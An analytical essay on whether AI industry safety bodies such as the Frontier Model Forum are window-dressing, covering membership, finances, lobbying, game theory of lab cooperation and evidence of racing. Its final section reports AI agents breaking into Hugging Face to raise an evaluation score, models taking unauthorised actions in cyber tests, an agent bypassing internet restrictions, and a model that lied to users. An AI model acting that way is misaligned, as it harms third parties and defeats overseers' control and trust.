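# Are AI industry safety forums window-dressing? The charge, the evidence and the tests

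## The Frontier Model Forum and the other industry safety bodies

In AI industry safety forums, companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems work together on the dangers of those systems. The main forum is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a US non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. All six companies compete to sell AI products. Critics call their joint safety work window-dressing, meaning that it makes the companies look responsible without changing how they behave. Defenders answer that the work is useful and that no company could do it alone.

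### Frontier labs and why they cooperate

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes a frontier model as a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use, and adds that lawmakers have tied this label, which shifts as models improve, to the amount of computation used in training. European Union law sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

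The Forum instead defines frontier models by their performance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. A company slightly less than a year behind the leader can therefore still qualify. At the launch, the privacy professionals' association IAPP quoted the founders' narrower original wording, which covered models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, that included only models better than any then in existence. The Forum says it chose the broader definition so that more organisations could contribute to its work.

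Frontier labs compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, but they say that safety needs joint work, partly for practical reasons. Many of the people who know how these models fail work inside the companies, and the founders said in Google's *Frontier Model Forum* that they wanted to pool the members' "technical and operational expertise." A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is as useful to one lab as to another. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, made a broader case in a post quoted by MediaPost: "We're all going to need to work together to make sure AI benefits everyone." The Frontier Model Forum later said its members had two motives, that getting safety right is the right thing to do and that safer AI is more useful to society.

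### Founding and mandates

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 26 July, four of them announced the Forum. Reporters immediately linked the launch to politics. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, said developers were uniting around voluntary guardrails before an expected push for binding law in the United States and the European Union that autumn. Confino's *Fortune* article, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (2023), called the new body a trade organisation and possibly the first true AI lobby.

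The founders set four aims in the text that Anthropic (2023) released that day: to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society, and support the use of AI against society's biggest problems. The Forum now lists three mandates, which are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help information flow between government, academia, civil society and industry. It no longer lists the aim of using AI against society's biggest problems. The Forum concentrates on severe risks to public safety, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks.

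In the announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders also promised to set up a charter, funding, a working group and an executive board. They said they would add an advisory board "over the coming months", with members from a diversity of backgrounds, to help guide strategy and priorities. The company board exists, and the Forum's current description of its governance mentions it and an executive director, but no advisory board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) doesn't mention an advisory board either.

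Chris Meserole has directed the Forum from the start. The founders announced his appointment on 25 October 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. He came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he had led the AI and Emerging Technology Initiative, according to BBB National Programs' *Chris Meserole*.

### Members

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum on 20 May 2024, so six of the seven companies in the White House announcement are now members. Both had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures in their development. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented membership as a continuation of Meta's work on a "safer and open AI ecosystem".

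The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out the conditions for joining in more detail. A company must prove it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also have a safety review process that can lead it to delay or suspend a model's deployment, and it must support outside research, including third-party evaluations. Finally, it must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years. The page describes no later review of whether members still meet these conditions.

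As of late 2026 the members appear to be the same six. The December 2025 annual report lists a director from each, and the Forum's list of announcements shows no member joining or leaving since May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, a release open for public comment until 21 December 2026, quotes officers of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. Nobody from Meta appears there, but this is weak evidence that Meta has left, since a press release need not quote every member. If the three-year rule already applied when Meta joined, its commitment runs at least to May 2027.

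Several large developers are not members of the Forum, including Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

### Legal form, money and lobbying

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. These organisations exist to serve the common interests of a line of business, and they pay no income tax on their dues. They do not face the lobbying limits that apply to charities under section 501(c)(3).

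Control rests with the companies. Each voting member appoints one director, as the Forum stated in its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which Siviq, a website that republishes US non-profit filings, carries in full. The directors in the annual report of December 2025 were:

| Company | Director | Post at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
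| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six hold posts in policy or public affairs. The Forum did not pay the company directors in its first year and estimated that each worked an average of one hour a week for it. Meserole and his staff do the day-to-day work. He joined in October 2023, and his first employee joined in March 2024. The annual report gives no headcount for later years.

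Member fees fund the Forum's work. In the year to June 2024 it took in $2.0 million in dues and spent $1.03 million, leaving almost half of its income unspent while it was still hiring. It spent $401,888 on pay and benefits, $202,278 on legal fees, $165,105 on advertising and $73,882 on travel. The Forum itself made no grants that year. At the time, a separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, managed the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund financed by the founding companies and several philanthropies. The Forum reported having a conflict-of-interest policy but no whistleblower policy.

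The Forum's operating revenue then rose to $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its annual report. Both totals would fit an equal fee of $500,000 per company if the four founders paid in the first year and all six members paid in the second, but the Forum has not stated the fee in either document. Programmes accounted for 55 per cent of spending in one of the two years and 61 per cent in the other, and most of the rest went on administration.

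The Forum says it "does not engage in lobbying". Its tax return is consistent with this but does not prove it. The Forum answered yes to a question on whether its only lobbying expenditure was in-house and came to $2,000 or less, so it could have spent nothing or any amount up to that limit. The return also shows no fees to outside lobbyists.

The Forum does put views to government. Between September 2024 and March 2026 it published five sets of comments in reply to US government drafts and requests for information, including one on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In June 2026 it testified at a House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on AI security. US lobbying law does not count committee testimony or replies to published requests for comment as lobbying contacts, so the Forum can do both and still say it does not lobby. That statement covers only the Forum, and its member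 companies lobby on their own account.

### Other bodies and pledges

The Forum is one of several arrangements through which AI companies have made joint promises. The arrangements differ in who has promised what, and to whom.

- September 2016, the Partnership on AI: Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded this non-profit, whose members, now including universities and civil society groups, undertake to one another to develop and share good practice.
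- July 2023, the White House voluntary commitments: seven companies promised the US government that they would test their models before release and take other safety measures.
- July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum: member companies promise the Forum, and so each other, their participation and their fees.
- May 2024, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks, rules that link dangerous capabilities in a model to required safeguards; Besley (2024), in *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes*, named Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among them.
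- September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia promised President Trump internal controls and outside auditors, in a voluntary agreement that NDTV Profit covered in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).
- Planned for late 2026 or early 2027, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA, a tentative name): Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would answer to a standards body of their own making, without government oversight, according to unnamed people familiar with the plan in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

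Companies' participation in these groups follows little pattern. xAI, Mistral and Zhipu are outside the Forum but signed the commitments in Seoul; xAI also signed the Accord in Washington. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the Accord, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

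## What the charge of window-dressing claims

The Forum is window-dressing if the public thinks better of its members for belonging, but they all build models exactly as they would have done alone. This could be true even if they pay their dues and send staff to its workshops. The opposite is substantive coordination, which changes what members do about safety.

Both definitions compare the members' conduct with what each would have done without the Forum, which nobody can observe directly. Even an excellent joint guide to testing would be window-dressing if every member already ran the tests in it. Observers similarly complained that AI firms already followed many of the practices they promised in the White House commitments of July 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech’s ‘Frontier Model Forum’ Tackles ‘Responsible AI’*.

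### Neighbouring notions

Critics of the technology industry use several related words, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Ethics washing is the oldest of these charges against AI companies. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, defined it as "embracing the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist government regulation" without a commitment to behave ethically. In one of his examples, an effort to reduce harassment on Twitter stalled, and an outside researcher who had taken part was left with the impression that the company cared more about deflecting criticism than about solving the problem. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics washing as using ethics for reputation while product roadmaps, release cycles and partnerships shape the real decisions. A single company can engage in ethics washing, whereas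 window-dressing as defined above takes several.

Safetywashing concerns measurement. *Safetywashing* (2024) uses the word for capability improvements misrepresented as safety advances. It compared safety benchmarks with general capabilities across dozens of models, and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rise with capability and training compute. A lab could therefore train a larger model, see its score on a safety benchmark rise for the same reason as its scores on most other benchmarks, and announce progress on safety, which the lab itself might believe. If a forum adopted a joint benchmark with this flaw, every member could report safety progress simply by continuing to race to build more capable models.

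Sociologists use the word "decoupling" for adopting a formal policy without letting it affect daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt formal structures because society expects them, gain legitimacy and resources by doing so, and then keep those structures separate from the work. One of their cases is the hospital that tries to ignore information on its own cure rates. In an AI company, decoupling would mean that the policy staff write a safety framework and the product staff release models on the dates they had already chosen. This can happen without anyone lying, and Meyer and Rowan thought that the people inside such organisations mostly act in good faith and work hard to make things function behind the façade. They also expected the organisations to avoid inspection, since an inspector would find the gap between policy and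 practice.

In regulatory capture, a public authority comes to serve the industry it oversees. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Confino that lawmakers depend on AI companies to explain how the systems work and, unless they are careful, may end up with lax policies that the companies have virtually co-written. Window-dressing, unlike capture, can leave the law unchanged. The two can also reinforce each other, because a company with a good reputation for safety makes a more persuasive adviser.

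A cartel has the opposite fault from window-dressing, because its members do coordinate, usually by fixing prices, and this harms the public. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explained why cooperation between competitors is sometimes harmful and sometimes not. Antitrust law forbids companies to agree to end a price war, because the price war benefits customers even though it hurts the companies. But a race that lowers safety hurts both the companies and the public, so both would benefit from an agreement to end it. An agreement among AI labs to delay their releases could be harmful or beneficial, since it might give them time for testing and also spare them from competing. Either way, it would not be window-dressing, because the members would have changed what they do.

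### The argument in four premises

Critics rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from its usual parts, it runs as follows.

1. The labs race on capability, and the race weakens safety.
2. The Forum binds no member to anything that would slow it down.
3. Membership still earns the labs trust and political credit.
4. That credit displaces stronger rules.

The critics conclude that the Forum does no good, or that it does net harm.

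Askell and colleagues, all three at OpenAI when they wrote, supplied a mechanism for the first premise. One company spends less on safety in order to develop faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so its rivals cut their own safety spending to keep up. Each company ends up roughly where it would have been anyway, but all of them are building riskier systems. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argued that regulation, liability and market pressure together keep safety in that industry from falling below a certain level. They found these incentives weaker in AI, where customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

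The mechanism depends on a first-mover advantage. Askell and colleagues conceded that this advantage may be weak or absent, since a follower can use the leader's research and learn from how the market responds to the leader's product. They said they were analyzing the more pessimistic scenarios and left open whether AI companies were in one.

Critics can cite the Forum's own membership conditions in support of the second premise. Each member must have a safety review that allows the company to delay a model but does not require it to. However, the premise is about obligations, and companies sometimes change their conduct without being obliged to.

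The third premise has a plausible motive behind it. Green noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft have told investors in official filings that products seen as unethical could damage their reputations and finances. Such companies have reason to seek credit for responsibility, and Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that they can get some by adopting the expected structures. Neither point shows that anyone trusts a lab more because it belongs to the Forum. Evidence of that could include officials citing membership as a reason to leave a company alone.

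The fourth premise is the hardest to establish because it is a causal claim: lawmakers would have adopted stronger rules if the labs' good standing had not dissuaded them. Critics often rely on timing, since the founders launched the Forum a few months before an expected push for binding rules. The timing fits a plan to prevent those rules, but it fits equally well with companies that expected regulation and wanted to agree on technical practice first.

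Even if all four premises are true, "net harm" follows only if the lost rules would have done more good than the Forum does. "No good" doesn't need the fourth premise, but it does require that slowing the labs is the only good a forum could do, which the second premise doesn't establish. A system for warning other companies of a cyberattack, for example, may prevent serious damage without slowing anyone. Much of the defence of industry forums rests on benefits of this kind.

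### Intent and effect

In the strong version of the charge, members intend to mislead by looking restrained while avoiding restraint. In the weak version, the forums have this effect whatever their members intend.

To prove the strong version, a critic needs evidence of the companies' intentions, such as internal messages, testimony from former employees, or records of lobbyists privately opposing what their employer supports in public. Public announcements help little, because sincere and insincere founders would publish much the same text. Green cites an ethnography of ethics work in Silicon Valley which found that "performing, or even showing off" a company's seriousness about ethics had become a more important sign of ethical practice than real changes to a product. The ethnography comes closer to showing what insiders thought than most evidence does, but it predates the Forum. It also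 describes a culture in which many people may have been sincere, so it does not prove a plan to deceive.

To support the weak version, a critic must compare members' conduct before and after they joined, or compare members with similar companies that didn't join, but doesn't need to know anyone's motives. The comparison with outsiders is open to a selection effect, because companies that were already more careful may be the ones that join a safety body, and the body would then seem to have made them careful. A critic who adds the fourth premise must also show that lawmakers could have adopted a stronger rule and gave it up because of the voluntary alternative.

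Neither version implies the other. Companies might found a forum for show, hire capable staff to make it look serious, and find that the staff have built something useful. Sincere companies might found one that changes nothing, because their policy departments attend the meetings and their product departments never hear about them. Proof of the companies' motives therefore doesn't show whether the Forum works. The weak version matters more to the public, since a neglected danger does the same harm whatever the reason for the neglect. Motives matter mainly for what happens next, because members who learn that their forum is failing have a reason to repair it only if they are sincere.

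### The criticism at the 2023 launch

The charge dates from the Forum's launch. In *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, a short article for the technology site Futurism, Harrison Dupré called the new body "mostly symbolic", arguing that no government could enforce its rules through fines, sanctions or prosecutions. She described the safety commitment required of new members as general and mostly unspecified, and pointed out that the founders had a financial incentive to keep producing AI products. But she also welcomed the discussions between the companies and called the Forum a start. Her complaint is the weak version of the charge and rests on the second premise. She moves rather quickly from the absence of government enforcement to the absence of any effect.

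Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, went further in comments to the *Financial Times*, as reported by PYMNTS. "The regulation needs to come externally," she said, from a government that represents the people and can constrain what the companies do. The newspaper also reported sceptics' view that the Forum was a way for the companies to avoid stronger regulation. That view is the fourth premise, and it is closer to the strong version of the charge because it attributes a purpose to the founders. Critics raised the same worry in 2026 about the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

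Bender's second objection was that fear of machines that "come alive and take over" distracts people from present problems, among which she named "data theft, surveillance and putting everyone in the gig economy". On this view, even a forum that strictly restrained its members would be working on the wrong things. The Forum concentrates on severe risks, which gives the objection some force. But a forum can neglect some harms and still reduce others, so this objection is better treated separately from the charge of window-dressing.

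Fagan's comments to Confino were milder. He assumed that nobody who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist, and he counted any attempt to influence policymaking as lobbying. That definition is far broader than the legal one the Forum uses when it says it doesn't lobby. Yet he expected lawmakers to treat the Forum "cautiously, but also take advantage of it", because the companies know things about their systems that regulators do not. He thought it was up to policymakers to prevent undue influence. When Confino asked the four founders for comment, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI referred him to the press release, and Anthropic did not reply.

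All these critics were judging an announcement. In July 2023 the Forum had no director, employees or published work, so they were predicting its effects from the founders' incentives and the record of self-regulation elsewhere. The latest evidence they had from inside an AI industry body was three years old.

### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI, the older of the industry's joint bodies, in about 2019. It said at the time that it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", and that ethical principles could only be a first step and needed binding safeguards alongside them.

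Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) in October 2020. In its letter to the Partnership's leaders, it wrote that it had seen "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" there. It had joined to influence companies' behavior, but it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", and it said the Partnership had not led them to consult civil society systematically. This is the weak version of the window-dressing charge. Access Now accused nobody of bad faith and thanked the Partnership for a good learning experience.

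In its letter, Access Now also objected that the Partnership would not support an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. VentureBeat reported that the Partnership had produced an educational resource on facial recognition but had taken no position on whether the technology should be used. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, were among its best-known sellers. A body that works by consensus is very unlikely to call for a ban on its own members' products, so the disagreement was almost inevitable. It shows how little restraint such a body can ask for, but not whether the Partnership changed anything else.

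Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that her organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said its corporate members had already made some incremental changes, and gave the example of Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a challenge, overseen by the Partnership, to detect deepfakes (fabricated images and video). She also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those issues internally, but she declined to name the organisations that had taken part, so outsiders could not check the claim. Taking part in a technical challenge also costs a large company little and doesn't require it to give anything up.

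A larger change had come that June, during mass protests in the United States, when Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary moratoriums on selling facial recognition to police. Both companies were members of the Partnership, which had not called for the moratoriums. They gave up some sales, at least for a time, but one episode can't show that public pressure works and forums do not.

Access Now's resignation is a limited precedent for the Forum, because the group was one member among more than a hundred, stayed for about a year, and had priorities unusually far from those of the companies. But the Partnership gave outsiders a much larger role than the Forum does, which strengthens the comparison. Over half of the Partnership's members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, and Green, who cites the resignation, still concluded that such groups did not appear to have significant influence.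 At the Forum, the member companies appoint every director, and no civil society group is a member.

### When talk is enough

The best general reply to the charge is that some kinds of cooperation need no binding rules. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes this point precise. In the two games below, the illustrative numbers show how much each lab values an outcome, with Lab A's number first in each pair.

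In the first game, two labs want to warn each other of attacks. Each can monitor a new, secure channel or stay with an older, slower one, and warnings get through only if both monitor the same channel.

| | Lab B uses the new channel | Lab B uses the old channel |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A uses the new channel | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Lab A uses the old channel | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game. Both labs prefer the new channel, but neither wants to move alone, so without communication they may stay where they are. Suppose Lab A announces that it will switch. Lab B has good reason to believe this, because both labs get zero if they end up on different channels, so Lab A would gain nothing by misleading it. One meeting can therefore raise each lab's payoff from 1 to 3 without a contract, an inspector or a penalty. A forum that only held that meeting would do real good, even though it would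 be cheap to run and unable to enforce anything.

In the second game, each lab has a model ready and can either wait three months for further safety tests or release it at once.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Lab A releases now | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both labs would rather wait together than release together, yet each does better by releasing, no matter what the other does. If Lab B waits, Lab A gets 5 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If Lab B releases, Lab A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Both labs can attend the meeting, sign the statement and still release the next morning. A promise to wait is no evidence that a lab will wait, because a lab that meant to release at once would make the same promise, hoping its rival would hold back.

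Askell and colleagues give a general condition that covers both games. Let *p* be the probability, in Lab A's judgement, that Lab B will cooperate. Let *a* be Lab A's payoff when both cooperate, *b* its payoff when it cooperates alone, *c* its payoff when it defects against a cooperating rival, and *d* its payoff when both defect. It is then rational for Lab A to cooperate if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

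In the channel game the condition becomes 3*p* > 1 − *p*, so Lab A should switch if it thinks the chance that Lab B will switch is above one in four. Lab A can easily gain that much confidence through talk. In the release game the condition becomes 3*p* > 4*p* + 1, which no probability satisfies, so no amount of trust is enough. The only payoff that differs between the games is *c*, the reward for defecting while the other lab cooperates, which is 0 in the channel game and 5 in the release game.

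The paper uses this inequality to derive five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust each other more, gain more from mutual cooperation, lose less by cooperating alone, gain less by exploiting a cooperative rival, and lose more from mutual defection. Promises alone can supply only trust. The other four conditions depend on payoffs, which regulation and liability change. In the release game, a 3-point fine for releasing early would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. Without an outside penalty, members would have to back their promises with costly signals, which are acts that an uncommitted company would lose too much by imitating.

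Askell and colleagues discuss why restraint need not be as hard as the release game makes it look. Labs release models repeatedly, so a lab that breaks a promise this spring may find that its rivals ignore its promises in the autumn. Repetition makes the situation more like a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if confident enough that the other will. But retaliation works only if companies can see who defected, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping a safety agreement. They also warn that very rapid progress could turn the repeated game back into something like a single round, because a decisive lead would leave no later rounds in which to retaliate.

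The other reason is that payoffs depend on beliefs. A lab that thinks an untested model is harmless will value an early release more than one that expects an accident that would hurt the whole industry. If a forum's research persuades the first lab that the danger is real, that lab will see less to gain from defecting, even without a rule or fine. Promises alone do not remove the incentive to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, but evidence can change the perceived payoffs enough that the labs are no longer in one. Technical work on risk could therefore lead labs to show restraint, although its influence is weak where the commercial reward is large.

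Defenders of the Forum can use the channel game to answer critics who infer from the lack of binding rules that it is useless. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2022) warns of a similar mistake, in which scholars and policymakers who have seen companies misuse ethics come to treat the whole subject as trivial. Critics can use the release game to answer defenders who cite workshops and publications as proof that the labs are holding each other back.

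The charge therefore has to be judged separately for two kinds of activity. One is common-interest cooperation, such as warning each other of attacks, which benefits every member even while they compete. The second premise may be entirely true of this kind without counting against the Forum, and the test is whether the warnings arrive and members act on them. The other is restraint, in which a member gives up speed, revenue or advantage on condition that others do too. For restraint, the second premise is close to decisive unless something other than the Forum's rules gives members a reason to keep their word.

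Joint safety research, which looks like common-interest cooperation, can turn into restraint. Askell and colleagues observed that research ideas, data and code are hard to separate from a company's product plans. A lab that shares a finding may therefore be giving away part of its lead.

The third and fourth premises apply to both kinds, because the public and lawmakers seldom distinguish the two. A forum may earn its reputation honestly, by passing on warnings, and its members may then benefit from that reputation when a legislature asks whether they can be trusted to slow down.

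## Whether the member labs race, and whether they have ever slowed down

The charge of window-dressing starts from the claim that the labs are racing to build more capable AI and that this weakens safety. If they aren't racing, a forum has little to restrain. If they are racing but still slow down when they see danger, the lack of binding rules matters less than critics suppose.

### How fast the lead changes

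Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These figures run to about July 2026, when Epoch AI announced the finding in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

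The count is of models, so it includes cases where a company beat its own record. By the scores in Epoch's table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro took it back 23 days later. OpenAI also released the next three models to set a new high, in February, March and April 2026. But its rivals were very close behind. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released a model that scored 155.6 and OpenAI released one that scored 155.9. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 161.0. The error ranges of those two scores overlap almost completely.

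Such figures show close competition. A capability race also requires each lab to speed up because it expects its rivals to, and lab employees are the best witnesses to that. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Jacob Coxon, a scientist who resigned from Anthropic that September, warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before him, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". People who resign over safety are not a fair sample of staff, but the statement's signatories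 include many who stayed and who run the research.

Askell and colleagues' account of how a race erodes safety depends on a first-mover advantage. Leads of seven weeks suggest that being first does not shut rivals out for long. With leads that short, a developer that spends an extra two months on tests can also expect to lose first place. The commercial stakes are high, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue.

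### Competitor clauses in the safety frameworks

Three members of the Forum have safety frameworks that take the race between labs into account. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

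Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them "may depend" on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It reasoned that the safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provided them.

Anthropic changed its commitments more than the other member labs because it had promised more to begin with. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Kaplan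 defended the change to *Time*, saying unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

The reasoning has some force, because one company's caution protects the public less if a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons. But each company decides for itself whether a rival has behaved badly enough to justify relaxing its own rules, and the rival can be a company outside the Forum. In the release game described earlier, the clauses permit a lab that would get 0 by waiting alone to release alongside its rival and get 1.

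These clauses are unusually direct evidence of what the race does to safety rules, since the companies wrote them. They don't show that any company has lowered its safeguards. Anthropic's case shows how far conduct can diverge from rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The remark appears in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post very critical of the company. By that account, Anthropic began holding the model back in February, the same month it dropped its promise to make such a delay.

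### Shorter tests and late reports

The evidence on testing is thinner and mostly older. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts may be true, and a short automated test can be better than a long manual one. However, people discover some dangerous capabilities only after working with a model for weeks, and it isn't clear that automation can replace that work.

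Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model's safety tests, some weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, but the public was using the model before it could see the test results.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, which Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) called a first for a major model. For about two years most of the leading labs, including Anthropic, had voluntarily given government testers access before or shortly after a release. That same month, Amodei called for outside evaluators to have more access to AI companies. The decision shows how easily a lab can drop a voluntary practice, though it does not prove that Anthropic skipped the test to save time.

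Nobody has published a consistent series of testing times across companies, so these cases can't show a trend. They are what one would expect if competition were reducing safety work, but other explanations fit some of them.

### The pauses of summer 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. It wanted the leading labs to take part together and to be able to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not believe the call was genuine, and said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

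Then, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Kahn put the pause at two weeks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had also paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

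Anthropic followed at the end of August, after disclosing that its own models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. It paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Researchers who work on pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data, switched to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. But Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

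Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the employees' letter with both pauses, but the text of the letter makes that doubtful. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to pause, and they disagreed about what pacing should mean. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The letter may have made it easier for managers to stop work, but the companies cited the incidents. Fortune also quoted Roon, an X commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who called the pauses a possible success for pacing but wanted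 the next one done "proactively".

Observers noticed a general slowing at the frontier. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to the yellow flag in a Formula 1 race, which requires drivers to slow down and forbids overtaking. He acknowledged that the comparison is flawed because the labs had no formal agreement to slow. Racing drivers obey the flag because officials can see and punish anyone who doesn't.

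OpenAI stopped again in September, when it paused training and other work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the flagship model it had launched earlier that month. Fladgate reported that the new model was adept at lying to users in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar".

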